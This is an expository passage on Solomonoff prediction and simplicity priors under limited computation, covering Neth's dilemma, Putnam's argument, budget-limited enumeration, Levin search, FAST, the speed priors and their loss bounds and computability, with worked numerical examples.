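Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the standard defences of the theory undermine each other. One defence answers the objection that predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. On one machine, the shortest program that prints ten 0s may go on printing 0s, while on another it may switch to 1s, so the two versions of M make opposite forecasts. Defenders answer that the versions will agree in the long run. Each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it, so neither rules out anything the other allows. A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins (1962) then implies that, with probability 1 according to either version, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as the data come in.

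The other defence is that people can use computable approximations to M, which is itself uncomputable. But by Putnam's argument, each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and a different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The theorem then no longer applies, and disagreement can grow with more data. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart: if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two priors polarizing, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities approaches 1 as both learn from the same data.

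The two predictors built from Laplace's rule show how this can happen. Before any data, the one that includes the alternating sequence gives a probability of 1/2 to the bits alternating forever, while Laplace's rule alone gives that event zero. Suppose the first ten bits are 0101010101. Laplace's rule gives this string a probability of 1 in 2,772, so the first predictor's probability that the bits will alternate forever rises to about 99.96%, while the second's stays at zero. The first now gives a probability of nearly 1 that the next bit is 0, while the second still gives 1/2. Their predictions will not converge, however long the bits keep alternating.

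Solomonoff's theory therefore can't both guarantee convergence and guide anyone who has to compute, because with computable approximations the choice of machine may affect predictions forever. A defender of the theory could respond by accepting only approximations that agree about what is impossible. Neth objects that all of them would then rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption about the world that the theory was meant to avoid.

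A referee suggested instead avoiding the dilemma by treating M as one's real probabilities and the approximations only as tools for calculating them. Neth agrees that this would work if anyone could hold an uncomputable prior, but doubts that a physical system can. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg accepts the dilemma and says it arises because every computable approximation loses M's universal reliability.

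The dilemma seems sound, but it doesn't make every difference between priors permanent. If two mixtures contain the same hypotheses with different positive weights, neither rules out anything the other allows, so the convergence theorem still applies. The disagreement in the example lasts because one predictor has a hypothesis the other lacks.

### Hypotheses from outside, and the choice of what to leave out

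Putnam thought that scientists escape his argument because they don't work from a fixed list of hypotheses. They use the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data, so they eventually settle on any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. But Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, argues that a mixture can take in new proposals too, so this gives scientists no advantage over a Bayesian predictor.

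Adding newly proposed hypotheses does not help if a computable process generates them. That process and the predictor together form one larger computable predictor, which also fails on some computable sequence. The same is true of a predictor whose computing budget doubles with every observation. Sterkenburg concludes that either science cannot discover some computable patterns or science is uncomputable.

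Carnap avoided the contradiction by dropping the requirement that a method learn every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a law that makes the objects at prime-numbered positions red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He would consider only laws in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it. But a program of a few lines can generate Putnam's pattern, so Carnap's restriction excludes some hypotheses that are short and easy to compute.

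Over a long sequence, leaving a hypothesis out can increase a predictor's loss far more than giving it too little weight. If a predictor lowers a hypothesis's weight from 1/4 to 1/1,024, its regret bound against that hypothesis rises by a total of 8 bits, however long the sequence is. If it leaves the hypothesis out, it may lose a bit or more on every observation. Every computable predictor leaves out some computable hypotheses, so it matters a great deal which ones it omits.

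## How a computing budget sets the width of a simplicity prior

A predictor that looks for hypotheses by trying programs one after another has to leave out those it has no time to reach. The number it can try depends on its computing budget B, the total number of elementary steps it can perform. "Width" here means the range of description lengths over which hypotheses can affect the predictions. This is a working definition, since the word has no standard technical sense in work on universal induction.

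Three things can limit the prior's width. Its weights may fall quickly as programs get longer. It may have a cutoff, a length beyond which every program has zero weight. And the predictor may be unable to run some programs within its budget, whatever their weight.

Suppose a 100-bit program correctly predicts every bit of a sequence, and the only serious alternative is that the bits are fair coin flips. Under the coin hypothesis, the probability of the observed sequence halves with each bit. If the program has a prior weight of 2^(−100), its posterior weight therefore matches that of the coin hypothesis after about 100 observations. Under a steeper prior that gives the program 2^(−200), this takes about 200. If the prior excludes programs longer than 80 bits, it never happens. It also doesn't happen if the predictor lacks the computing power to run the program, but a faster computer can change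 that.

Much of the fall in weight occurs because there are more long programs than short ones, and it requires no preference for short programs. Suppose a prior gives all programs of n bits together a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)), which sums to 1 over all lengths, and divides it equally among the 2^n strings of that length. The totals for 100 and 101 bits differ by only 2%. But the 100-bit total is divided among about 10^30 programs, so each has a weight of about 2^(−113).

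*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, a post on LessWrong, applies the same idea to scientific theories. Suppose two theories start with equal weight, and one allows 4 possible orbits for a planet while the other allows 1,024. If each theory divides its weight evenly among its orbits, each orbit gets 1/8 in the first theory and 1/2,048 in the second. The more flexible theory therefore gives each orbit less weight, even without an explicit penalty on complexity. The post acknowledges that the result depends on what counts as one theory. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy could be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. Equal weights are also impossible when there are infinitely many theories.

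### Dividing a budget among programs

Suppose a predictor has B steps in total and no information about which programs are promising. It can give each program p a share of 2^(−|p|) · B steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. If the programs form a prefix-free set, the shares add up to at most B by Kraft's inequality.

Let t(p) be the number of steps that p needs to reproduce all the observations so far and forecast the next one. The predictor gets a forecast from p only if t(p) is no larger than p's share. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

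|p| + log2 t(p) ≤ log2 B.

For any given string, the smallest value that the left-hand side takes among programs that print it is the string's Levin complexity.

With a budget of 2^80 steps, about 1.2 × 10^24, the limits are as follows.

| Steps the program needs | Longest program within reach |
|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 70 bits |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 60 bits |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 50 bits |
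| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 40 bits |
| 2^60 (about a billion billion) | 20 bits |

A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would use up this budget in two weeks. Doubling the budget adds one bit to every row, and a millionfold increase adds about 20. The same computer would have to run for about 43 trillion years to reach 100-bit programs that need 2^30 steps.

Dividing the steps differently wouldn't help the predictor much. There are 2^50 programs of 50 bits, so splitting 2^80 steps equally among them gives each one 2^30 steps, the same as its share based on length. An equal split among all programs of up to 50 bits would also leave short programs with less time, cutting a 20-bit program's share from 2^60 steps to about 2^30.

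The budget also has to cover the whole record. A program that takes a thousand steps per observation needs about 2^30 steps for a million observations and 2^40 for a billion. With a fixed budget of 2^80 steps, the longest such program the predictor can test shrinks from 50 bits to 40 as the record grows. More data would let the predictor recognise longer hypotheses, but it also leaves fewer steps per observation to test them.

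This limit applies only to blind enumeration, in which the predictor tries every program and uses nothing it learns from one to help with another. If a scientist proposes a particular 10,000-bit program, the predictor doesn't have to search for it, and with a budget of 2^80 steps it can easily run that program for 2^30 steps. Predictors can also share work between hypotheses, as Laplace's rule does. Context trees, a method from data compression, average over enormous numbers of hypotheses by reusing their common parts.

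### The cost of a wrong width

Giving a hypothesis too little weight raises the predictor's regret bound by a fixed amount, while excluding it can add a bit or more of loss on every observation. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the data exactly. If programs of n bits have weight 2^(−n), the bound is 100 bits, and a steeper prior with weights of 2^(−2n) raises it to 200. If the prior instead excludes programs longer than 80 bits, and the best remaining hypothesis is a fair coin, the predictor loses a million bits over a million observations.

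But a steep prior can do as much harm as a cutoff when the record is short. If the data end after 150 observations, a program that starts 200 bits behind the coin never overtakes it.

A prior can also be too flat. If it gives equal weight to all strings of up to 100 bits, each has a weight of about 2^(−101). If a 10-bit program generates the data, the predictor's regret relative to that program is then bounded by about 101 bits. A prior that favoured short programs could have lowered this bound to about 10 bits. The difference is also a fixed total that doesn't grow with the amount of data.

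A predictor with a reach of 50 bits would gain almost nothing by removing prior weight from longer programs, even though it can't use them. Under the prior that gives length n a total weight of 1/(n(n + 1)), all lengths above 50 bits together hold 1/51 of the weight. Moving that weight to the shorter programs would reduce the predictor's total log loss by at most 0.03 bits, however long it runs. The predictor will also need the weight on longer programs if its budget grows.

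### Budgets that grow

The predictor can follow longer programs over time only if its computing budget grows faster than the record of observations. If it gets a fixed number of new steps with each observation, its width stays the same. With 2^60 steps per observation, it can follow programs of up to 50 bits that take 2^10 steps per observation, and the limit is still 50 bits after a billion observations. If the number of steps per observation doubles every year, the limit rises by about one bit a year.

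Waiting to run a program can add far more to the regret bound than the program's prior weight does. Suppose a 60-bit program of this speed generates the data, and the predictor makes one observation a second. The predictor can first run the program after about ten years. If it treats the program's missing forecasts as coin tosses until then, its regret is at most 60 bits for the weight plus one bit for each observation made while waiting. Ten years contain about 316 million seconds, so the wait accounts for nearly all of the bound.

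A total budget that doubles with every observation would admit longer programs much sooner. At the 117th observation, it would first admit a 100-bit program that takes 2^10 steps per observation. No physical computer could sustain this growth for long. Even a predictor with this budget would, by Putnam's argument, fail on some computable sequences.

### Whether every prior must favour simplicity in the end

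The choice of decay rate would matter less if probability theory already forced predictors to favour simple hypotheses. *A proof of Occam's razor*, a 2010 LessWrong post, claims something close to this. It assumes that every hypothesis is a finite string of words from a finite vocabulary, and that each has a positive whole number as its complexity, with only finitely many hypotheses at each level. It concludes that if infinitely many hypotheses share a total probability of 1, they must on average become less probable as complexity increases.

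A prior over an infinite list of hypotheses can give only finitely many of them more than a given weight. *What is an anti-Occamian prior*, a later question on the same site, concludes from this that no prior can keep favouring longer hypotheses forever.

This result is proved, but it is weaker than Occam's razor in several ways. Commenters on the 2010 post pointed out that the proof doesn't rely on any particular meaning of "complexity". One replaced it with "flubbity", an invented quantity that could be anything as long as only finitely many hypotheses have each value. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan made the same point in a comment on zulupineapple's *Against Occam's Razor* (2018), saying that however one lists the hypotheses, those far enough down the list have little total probability. He still thinks this gives a weak form of the razor, because the simple hypotheses on any list eventually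 run out and the later ones have to be complicated.

The proof also does not establish how fast the weights fall. They can fall as slowly as a finite total allows, and need not halve with each additional bit. The proof does not limit the combined weight of long programs either. A prior can put 99% of its weight on programs longer than a million bits and still satisfy the theorem, provided that the individual weights eventually fall.

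The theorem's most serious weakness for a predictor with a budget is that it covers only what happens eventually. One commenter on the 2010 post supposed that no being in the universe can think of a hypothesis more complex than some level W. The preference for simplicity might start only after W, where it could never affect anyone. zulupineapple likewise replied to Yuan that people could write down only finitely many hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe, and that a prior over those can penalize simplicity as heavily as one likes.

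Another argument for Occam's razor, from machine learning, is that a simple rule that has correctly classified many examples will probably do well on new ones from the same source. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes the common view that such results explain or prove the razor. One reason for doubt is that the guarantee can depend on the number of rules tested and not on their length. If someone chooses 1,000 rules and then tests them all on 10,000 independent examples, a standard inequality shows with 95% confidence that every rule's error rate on those examples is within about 2.3 percentage points of its true error rate. Short programs benefit because there are few of them, but 1,000 very long programs get the same guarantee as 1,000 short ones.

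### Reversing the order of the simplest hypotheses

In an answer to *What is an anti-Occamian prior*, Steven Byrnes described a prior that satisfies the theorem but would look perverse to anyone who used it. It ranks the N simplest hypotheses, for some enormous N, from the most complex to the simplest, and gives the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. The remaining weight of 2^(−N) can be divided among all the other hypotheses in any way.

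If N were 4, the most complex of the four hypotheses would have a weight of 1/2 and the simplest would have 1/16. All other hypotheses would share the remaining 1/16, and their weights would eventually have to fall. Byrnes's N is 3↑↑↑↑↑3, where the arrows denote repeated exponentiation, which is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A predictor would never get far enough down the list to reach the region where simpler hypotheses are favoured.

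Byrnes suggested that limited computation might rule this prior out, because a larger N would need a larger computer, and a human brain is too small for his N. He admitted that this isn't strictly correct, since the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable on a computer of any size. But he asked whether there is some truth in it, perhaps in how the computation needed for an efficient approximation grows with N.

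Limited computation does restrict this particular prior, but not enough to rule it out. Nearly all the weight is on the most complex of the N hypotheses, which are about log2 N bits long. If N is 3↑↑↑↑↑3, no physical computer could store even one of them. But if N is 2^1,000,000, each is about a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes. The top 20 hold all but a millionth of the total weight, and a cheap phone could store them and run each for a while. So the size of the computer limits log2 N, and a small computer can apply the reversed order to far more hypotheses than it could ever enumerate.

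The reversed order is a poor choice because it allows very large regret on simple patterns. The simplest of the N hypotheses has a weight of 2^(−N), so its regret bound is N bits. Even if N is only 2^50, a predictor might lose about 10^15 bits before it recognises the simplest pattern on its list. This is a strong reason to avoid the prior if one expects simple patterns, but it doesn't prove that simple patterns are likely.

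Donald Hobson replied to Byrnes with an anti-simplicity procedure that needs very little computation. It starts by giving all bit strings the same probability, then searches for short programs and lowers the probability of any string that one of them prints. The search can stop at any time.

For strings of 20 bits, each of the 1,048,576 possibilities starts with a probability of about one in a million. Suppose a brief search finds short programs for twenty 0s, twenty 1s and the two alternating strings, and the procedure divides the probability of each by 1,000. If the data begin with nineteen 0s, the only strings still possible are twenty 0s, which the procedure has penalised, and nineteen 0s followed by a 1, which it hasn't. The procedure therefore forecasts a 1 with a probability of 99.9%. A longer search would soon find a short program for the second string too, and the forecast would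 move back toward even odds.

Hobson's procedure shows that a predictor with limited computation need not favour simplicity. Even a few seconds of searching is enough for it to count against some of the simplest patterns. Before the search has found any patterns, the procedure is just a fair coin, which needs about as little computation as any predictor. The procedure doesn't settle the narrower conjecture about N, because it uses a different prior and deals with strings of data instead of programs.

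Limited computation still gives a practical reason to try simple hypotheses early. A commenter on *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* expects that a good method would examine models in order of simplicity and discard those that look like they need too much computation to evaluate. There are exponentially fewer simple models than complex ones, so testing them uses a small part of the computing budget. The commenter also suspects that some model only slightly more complex than the simplest will usually give similar predictions with less computation, but no one in the post's discussion proves this.

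zulupineapple goes further and suggests that simplicity priors succeed because they resemble a "lazy" prior, which favours whichever model is easiest to work with. The two can disagree. If mathematicians have built powerful tools for a complex theory and none for a simpler rival, the lazy prior may favour the complex one. Another commenter, daozaich, objected that this confuses using a model with believing it. But he also saw a computational advantage in a single weight that combines probability and convenience, because calculating them separately may be harder than calculating their product. zulupineapple accepted that the lazy prior mostly encodes judgements about usefulness.

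### Choosing a class of models under a budget

Agarwal, Duchi and colleagues (2011), in *Oracle inequalities for computationally budgeted model selection*, study a related choice in a setting where they can prove how well a limited predictor does. The predictor must choose among several classes of models and then fit a model from one of them to data. A class might contain all linear rules that use a certain number of features. They measure success by risk, the expected loss on a new example from the same source.

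A rich class of models usually contains a better model than a simpler class does, but finding that model reliably takes more examples. Classical methods therefore add a complexity penalty to each model's average loss on the data, and the penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows. These methods assume that data are scarce and that the predictor has enough computation to fit every class to all the data. Agarwal and colleagues assume instead that computation is scarce. *Peter Bartlett on model complexity and sample size* (2012), which quotes a listener's account of a talk by one of them, describes a choice between using the computing budget for more data and using it for a more complex model.

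For a linear rule with d features fitted to n examples, the penalty is √(d/n), leaving out constant factors, and fitting takes about d · n steps. A budget of B steps therefore allows about B/d examples, which makes the penalty d/√B. Using a hundred times as many features makes the penalty 10 times as large if the sample is fixed, but 100 times as large if the budget is fixed, because each example takes more steps and the budget covers fewer of them.

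Suppose the budget is 10^8 steps, the best rule with 10 features has a risk of 0.20, and the best rule with 1,000 features has a risk of 0.15. The penalties for the two classes are 0.001 and 0.1, so the totals are 0.201 and 0.25, and the predictor should choose the smaller class. With a budget of 10^10 steps, the penalties fall to 0.0001 and 0.01. The totals are then 0.2001 and 0.16, so the predictor should choose the larger class. The source of the data is the same in both cases, so the larger budget alone justifies using the longer description.

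The tasks of the predictor include estimating how good the best rule in each class is, which takes part of its computing budget. Agarwal and colleagues compare it with an oracle that is given the best class in advance and uses the whole budget there. Their main result is that the predictor's risk need not be much higher than the oracle's. The size of the gap depends on whether the classes are related.

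If the K classes have no known relation to one another, the algorithm allocates computation one small unit at a time. Each unit goes to the class with the best estimated performance, after the estimates are adjusted generously in favor of classes that have been tested little. Under the conditions of the theorem, which include a way to average models from different classes, the extra risk after T units is about √(K/T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 classes and 10,000 units, √(K/T) is 0.1, and halving it takes four times as many units. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

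Dividing the budget among classes does much less harm if the classes are nested, so that each contains all the models of the one before. For example, there might be 1,000 classes of linear rules, with 1 to 1,000 features. Testing every class would give each a thousandth of the budget. The algorithm instead tests only those with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 features, and then 1,000, so each of these 11 classes gets an eleventh of the budget. If the best class has 10 features, the predictor can use the class with 16, which contains all the same rules and has a penalty less than twice as large.

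With a budget of 10^8 steps, the oracle's penalty for 10 features is 0.001. Testing all thousand classes raises this penalty to about 0.032, while testing only the short list gives about 0.005 for the class with 16 features. Under their bound, the predictor will with high probability do nearly as well as if it had known the right class but had a somewhat smaller budget. When the penalties grow at a moderate rate, as they do here, the reduction in budget depends only on the logarithm of the number of classes.

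*Oracle inequalities for computationally adaptive model selection* (Agarwal, Bartlett and Duchi, 2012) extended this to infinitely many nested classes. Penalties keep growing with complexity, so eventually a class's penalty exceeds the simplest class's loss plus penalty, and the predictor can ignore that class and all richer ones. For example, if the loss never exceeds 1, the budget is 10^8 steps and the penalty is d/√B, the predictor can ignore rules with much more than 10,000 features. The budget therefore sets a cutoff that, unlike a cutoff in a prior, rises as the budget grows. A predictor that doesn't know its budget in advance can run the method with a budget of 1, then 2, then 4, and so on. The last completed round uses at least a quarter of the total budget, so the guarantee is only slightly weaker.

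A predictor with a limited number of steps can fit a small class more accurately than a large one, which is a reason to favour simpler classes even if the truth isn't simple. The argument from usability couldn't supply this reason. But the theorems assume independent examples from an unchanging source and a list of classes drawn up in advance, and they guarantee little if every class on the list is poor.

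They also rely on a way of fitting models that blind enumeration lacks. If each of 10,000 features had a weight of 0 or 1, there would be 2^10,000 rules to try. The fitting methods avoid trying them all by repeatedly adjusting all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For linear rules with a suitable loss function, a small change in the weights makes a small change in the loss, so each step helps to choose the next. A predictor that searches among arbitrary programs usually can't do this, because changing a single bit of a program can alter its entire output.

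## Levin complexity and the speed priors

A predictor that gives each program a 2^(−length) share of its steps uses a schedule that the mathematician Leonid Levin devised for a different purpose, solving inversion problems. In these problems, one has a function and an output and must find an input that produces the output. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) dates Levin's algorithm to 1973. To factor 8,633, for example, one looks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Finding them takes some work, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 are right.

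Levin's algorithm needs no special method for the problem. It runs all programs side by side on the 2^(−length) schedule and checks every output. Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the checks are necessary because an arbitrary program may output anything, so the search is practical only when checking is quick. If a program p would solve the problem in t steps, including the check, the search finds a solution within about 2^|p| · t steps. The multiplier 2^|p| is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit one, but it stays the same as the numbers to be factored get larger.

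A predictor can use the same search to find a program that prints its record of observations. Checking a program is then trivial, because the predictor only has to compare the program's output with the record.

### The FAST algorithm and Levin complexity

No physical computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so a practical version has to work in phases. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an algorithm called FAST, which runs programs on Levin's schedule and prints whatever they output, instead of searching for a solution to a given problem. In phase i, FAST runs each program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps. It restarts the programs from the beginning in the next phase.

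| Program length | Steps in phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 512 |
| 2 bits | none | 1 | 2 | 256 |
| 3 bits | none | none | 1 | 128 |
| 10 bits | none | none | none | 1 |

Starting again wastes little time. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so the earlier phases together take about as long as the current one.

A program p that takes t(p, x) steps to print the string x first prints it in phase |p| + log2 t(p, x), rounded up. The string's Levin complexity, Kt(x), is the minimum of |p| + log2 t(p, x) over all programs that print x, so FAST first prints x in phase Kt(x), rounded up. For a string of n bits, Kt(x) is never much more than n, since a program can contain the whole string and copy it out.

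Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because running time adds to a program's score. If the lowest score found so far is 60, a 30-bit program that hasn't printed x after 2^30 steps can no longer improve on it.

The schedule matters little in theory. A simpler algorithm, SIMPLE, gives every second step to the first program on a list, every second remaining step to the second program, and so on, so the twentieth program gets only about one step in a million. But Hutter observes that the phased search is itself a program on SIMPLE's list, so SIMPLE is slower by at most a constant factor. He still recommends the phased search because that constant is large.

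Levin complexity treats one extra bit of program as equivalent to a doubling of the running time. In *Frontier Search*, Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues point out that some problems give good reason to favour either short programs or fast ones much more strongly. They derive the conditions under which a search can use other trade-offs between program length and running time.

### From a search schedule to a prior

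Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002) argues that a predictor needs some assumption about the resources used to generate its data. Some earlier priors assumed a fixed limit, such as a particular polynomial in the length of the data, but he saw no plausible justification for choosing one limit over another. His prior instead uses a postulate from the 2000 paper, that the strings that the most efficient way of computing everything cannot produce within time t should have a total probability inversely proportional to t. He motivated this partly by imagining that a computation with limited resources produces the universe, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that picture.

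FAST is the most efficient method in Schmidhuber's sense, since it prints every string as quickly as the string's fastest program does, up to a constant factor. Each phase takes about twice as long as the last, so the postulate suggests giving phase i a probability of 2^(−i). Within a phase, Schmidhuber weights programs by length, as Solomonoff did. This gives

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the outer sum runs over all phases i and the inner sum over the programs that print x in phase i.

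One can also define S by Schmidhuber's random procedure GUESS. The procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes i tosses, sets a limit of 2^i steps. It then runs a universal machine on random bits, halving the limit each time the machine reads another bit, and stops when the machine has used up its steps. Although the procedure stops with probability 1, its expected running time is infinite. A limit of 2^i steps has probability 2^(−i), so each possible value of i adds one step to the average limit.

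The procedure also explains why program length counts twice in this prior. The machine runs p only if the random bits match p, which has probability 2^(−|p|). Reading p halves the limit |p| times, so the original limit must have been at least 2^|p| · t, which has probability about 2^(−|p|)/t. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 2^(−2|p|)/t.

Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant, S_Kt, in which length counts only once. They also put Schmidhuber's prior into a comparable form, which is correct up to a constant factor. With each sum taken over the programs that print x, the three priors are:

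- Solomonoff's prior: M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)
- The 2016 variant: S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)
- Schmidhuber's prior: S(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

Suppose program p has 10 bits and needs 2^40 steps, while program q has 30 bits and needs 2^10 steps.

| Prior | Weight of p | Weight of q | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(−10) | 2^(−30) | p by a factor of 2^20 |
| S_Kt | 2^(−50) | 2^(−40) | q by a factor of 2^10 |
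| Schmidhuber's | 2^(−60) | 2^(−70) | p by a factor of 2^10 |

In this example, Schmidhuber's speed prior favours the slow program, p. To make up for one extra bit of length, a program must be four times as fast under his prior but only twice as fast under S_Kt. FAST, however, reaches q in phase 40 and p in phase 50, after about a thousand times as much work.

For long records, Schmidhuber recommends predicting the continuation with the lowest Levin complexity, but his prior can favour a different one. If p and q in the example have printed the same record, differ on the next bit, and are the only programs that matter, the rule predicts q's next bit, while the prior favours p's by about a thousand to one.

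### Slow strings and slow programs

Filan and colleagues call S_Kt a speed prior because it shares two properties with Schmidhuber's. One is that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. Every program that prints such a string takes more than t steps, and S_Kt divides a program's weight by its running time. Before this division, the weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so afterwards they add up to at most 1/t. (To avoid counting a string and its extensions separately, the proof counts each sequence only at the point where it first becomes too slow to print.)

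This bound affects even the simplest sequences, because printing a billion 0s takes at least a billion steps. M gives an endless run of 0s a positive probability, but under a speed prior every infinite sequence has probability zero. Suppose that one program, which prints a 0 at every step, accounts for nearly all of S_Kt's weight on runs of 0s. The weight of n 0s is then proportional to 1/n, so the probability of another 0 is n/(n + 1), which is 90% after nine 0s and 99.9% after 999. The remainder is the shortfall that a semimeasure allows, and here it reflects the chance that the output stops, not the chance of a 1. Over the first million 0s, the log loss adds up to about 20 bits, and it keeps growing with the logarithm of the length.

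The other shared property is that slow programs eventually stop mattering. Suppose a 20-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in 1,000 · n steps. S_Kt gives it a weight of 2^(−20)/(1,000 · n), and all the programs that need more than n² steps have a combined weight of at most 1/n². The ratio of the slow programs' weight to the fast program's is therefore at most about 10^9/n. This bound goes to zero, but it falls below 1% only after about 100 billion observations. If the fast program has 100 bits instead of 20, this takes about 10^35 observations, so the theorem is of little use for records of realistic length.

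### How well the speed priors predict

In an ordinary mixture, a hypothesis has a fixed starting weight, so the regret against it has a fixed limit. The time charge in a speed prior keeps growing, because a program takes longer to print a longer record. If p prints the first n bits in n^k steps, then S_Kt gives them a probability of at least 2^(−|p|)/n^k. Taking logarithms gives

log loss ≤ |p| + k · log2 n.

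For a 100-bit program that takes n² steps, the bound is about 140 bits after a million observations and 160 after a billion. M's bound is 100 bits in both cases. Since the extra loss grows only logarithmically, its average per observation still goes to zero.

The guarantee becomes useless if the running time doubles with each observation. For a program that takes 2^n steps, the bound on the loss is |p| + n bits, whereas a predictor that treats every bit as a coin toss loses only n. M would learn to predict the output of such a program because it is computable, but this bound doesn't show that S_Kt would.

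Filan and colleagues proved a similar result for random sources whose probabilities an algorithm can calculate to within a constant factor, in time polynomial in the length of the string. The proof turns the source into a machine that decodes programs. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each string of a given length, each with a width equal to its string's probability. A program is a binary fraction that picks out a small interval within one segment. If a string has a probability of 1/1,024, for example, a 12-bit program is enough.

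Every string x thus has a program that can be decoded in polynomial time and is only slightly longer than log2(1/μ(x)) bits, where μ(x) is the probability of x under the source. S_Kt(x) is therefore at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n. Its expected regret against the true source is at most of order log n, so S_Kt can learn the probabilities of a random source as well as the next bit of a deterministic one.

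This also limits other kinds of loss. Suppose each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Let L be the expected total loss of a predictor that knows the source. The extra loss of a predictor using S_Kt is then at most

2D + 2√(L · D),

where D is of order log n. If D is 100 and the informed predictor makes 100,000 mistakes in a million guesses, S_Kt makes at most about 6,500 more. If the informed predictor makes no mistakes, S_Kt makes at most 200. These figures only show how the formula works, because the constant in D depends on the source and can be large.

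Schmidhuber's prior has a similar guarantee for deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. The bound is 2|p| + k · log2 n bits, up to a constant, so the number of mistakes again grows only logarithmically. The same method of proof does not give a useful bound for random sources. Because program length counts twice, it shows only that S(x) is at least μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. For n tosses of a fair coin, μ(x) is 2^(−n), so the bound allows n bits of regret, one per toss.

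A weak bound doesn't prove that a predictor is bad, and the 2016 paper leaves open how well Schmidhuber's prior predicts random sequences. Filan and colleagues suspect that it lacks the guarantee they proved for S_Kt, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose the prior's values followed the squares of the source's probabilities, and the source produced 0s 90% of the time. The odds on a 0 would be 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, a forecast of about 98.8%. Using this forecast to guess the likelier bit would still give as many correct guesses as possible. Under log loss, however, the forecast would lose an average of about 0.18 bits more than necessary per observation, so regret would grow in proportion to the length of the record.

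### What it takes to compute the priors

Both speed priors are computable, but they take a long time to compute. The following results from the 2016 paper are about the time needed to calculate a prior's value to within a fixed small percentage.

| Strings to cover | S_Kt | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Every string of n bits | at most doubly exponential in n | at most exponential in n |
| Beginnings of a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | at most exponential in a polynomial | polynomial |
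| Every string, in polynomial time | impossible | impossible |

To approximate Schmidhuber's prior for x, a predictor runs FAST and adds up the weights of the programs that have printed x. After k phases, the remaining phases have a total probability of 2^(−k), so the missing weight is at most that. The predictor can stop once 2^(−k) is less than 1% of the sum so far. No algorithm can do this for M, because it can't determine how much weight is still missing.

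In the worst case, S(x) is about 2^(−2n), ignoring polynomial factors. The method then needs a little over 2n phases, and each additional bit of data roughly quadruples the work. The work is much less if some short program p prints x in f(n) steps. S(x) is then at least 2^(−2|p|)/f(n), so the number of steps grows roughly as 4^|p| · f(n), which is polynomial in n if f is.

The factor of 4^|p| is constant for any one sequence, but it severely limits the width of a prior computed in this way. The factor is about a million for a 10-bit program and about 10^30 for a 50-bit one. Computing the prior accurately takes far more computation than finding one program that fits the data. With 2^80 steps, a predictor can run every 50-bit program for 2^30 steps. By Filan and colleagues' count of the steps in each phase, the same budget guarantees an estimate of Schmidhuber's prior to within 1% only if a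 program of about 17 bits can print the data in 2^30 steps.

S_Kt is harder still, because it penalizes long programs less. After k phases, programs longer than k bits may together still add as much as 1/(k + 1) to the sum. The bound on the missing weight therefore falls roughly as 1/k, whereas for Schmidhuber's prior it halves with every phase. If a 10-bit program prints the data in a million steps, the method needs about 2 × 10^11 phases to guarantee S_Kt to within 1%, and the number of steps has tens of billions of digits. This is an upper bound for one method, and a better method may exist. Filan and colleagues didn't find a way to narrow the gap between their upper and lower bounds.

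The lower limit comes from Putnam's construction. If an algorithm could approximate either prior in polynomial time on all strings, a program could generate, also in polynomial time, a sequence that the approximation always predicts wrongly. But the prior would learn that sequence after a logarithmic number of mistakes, so no such algorithm exists. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's prior taking only polynomial time along each polynomial-time sequence, because the polynomial can differ between sequences and no single polynomial bounds the time for all of them.

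### Fixing the limits in advance

The mathematician Vladimir Vovk avoided this conflict in 1989 by choosing a time limit first, an approach that Filan and colleagues contrast with their own. He considered sources whose probabilities a machine can calculate within a fixed polynomial time, while reading a number of program bits that grows only logarithmically with the length of the record. He proved that a predictor that runs in polynomial time can learn all of these sources.

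Such a predictor is plausible because its limit on program length grows only logarithmically with the number of observations, n. There are 2^(c · log2 n), or n^c, strings of c · log2 n bits, so the number of runs needed to try them all is only polynomial in n. The prior widens very slowly as the data grow. If c is 2, for example, the programs may have about 20 bits after a thousand observations and about 40 after a million.

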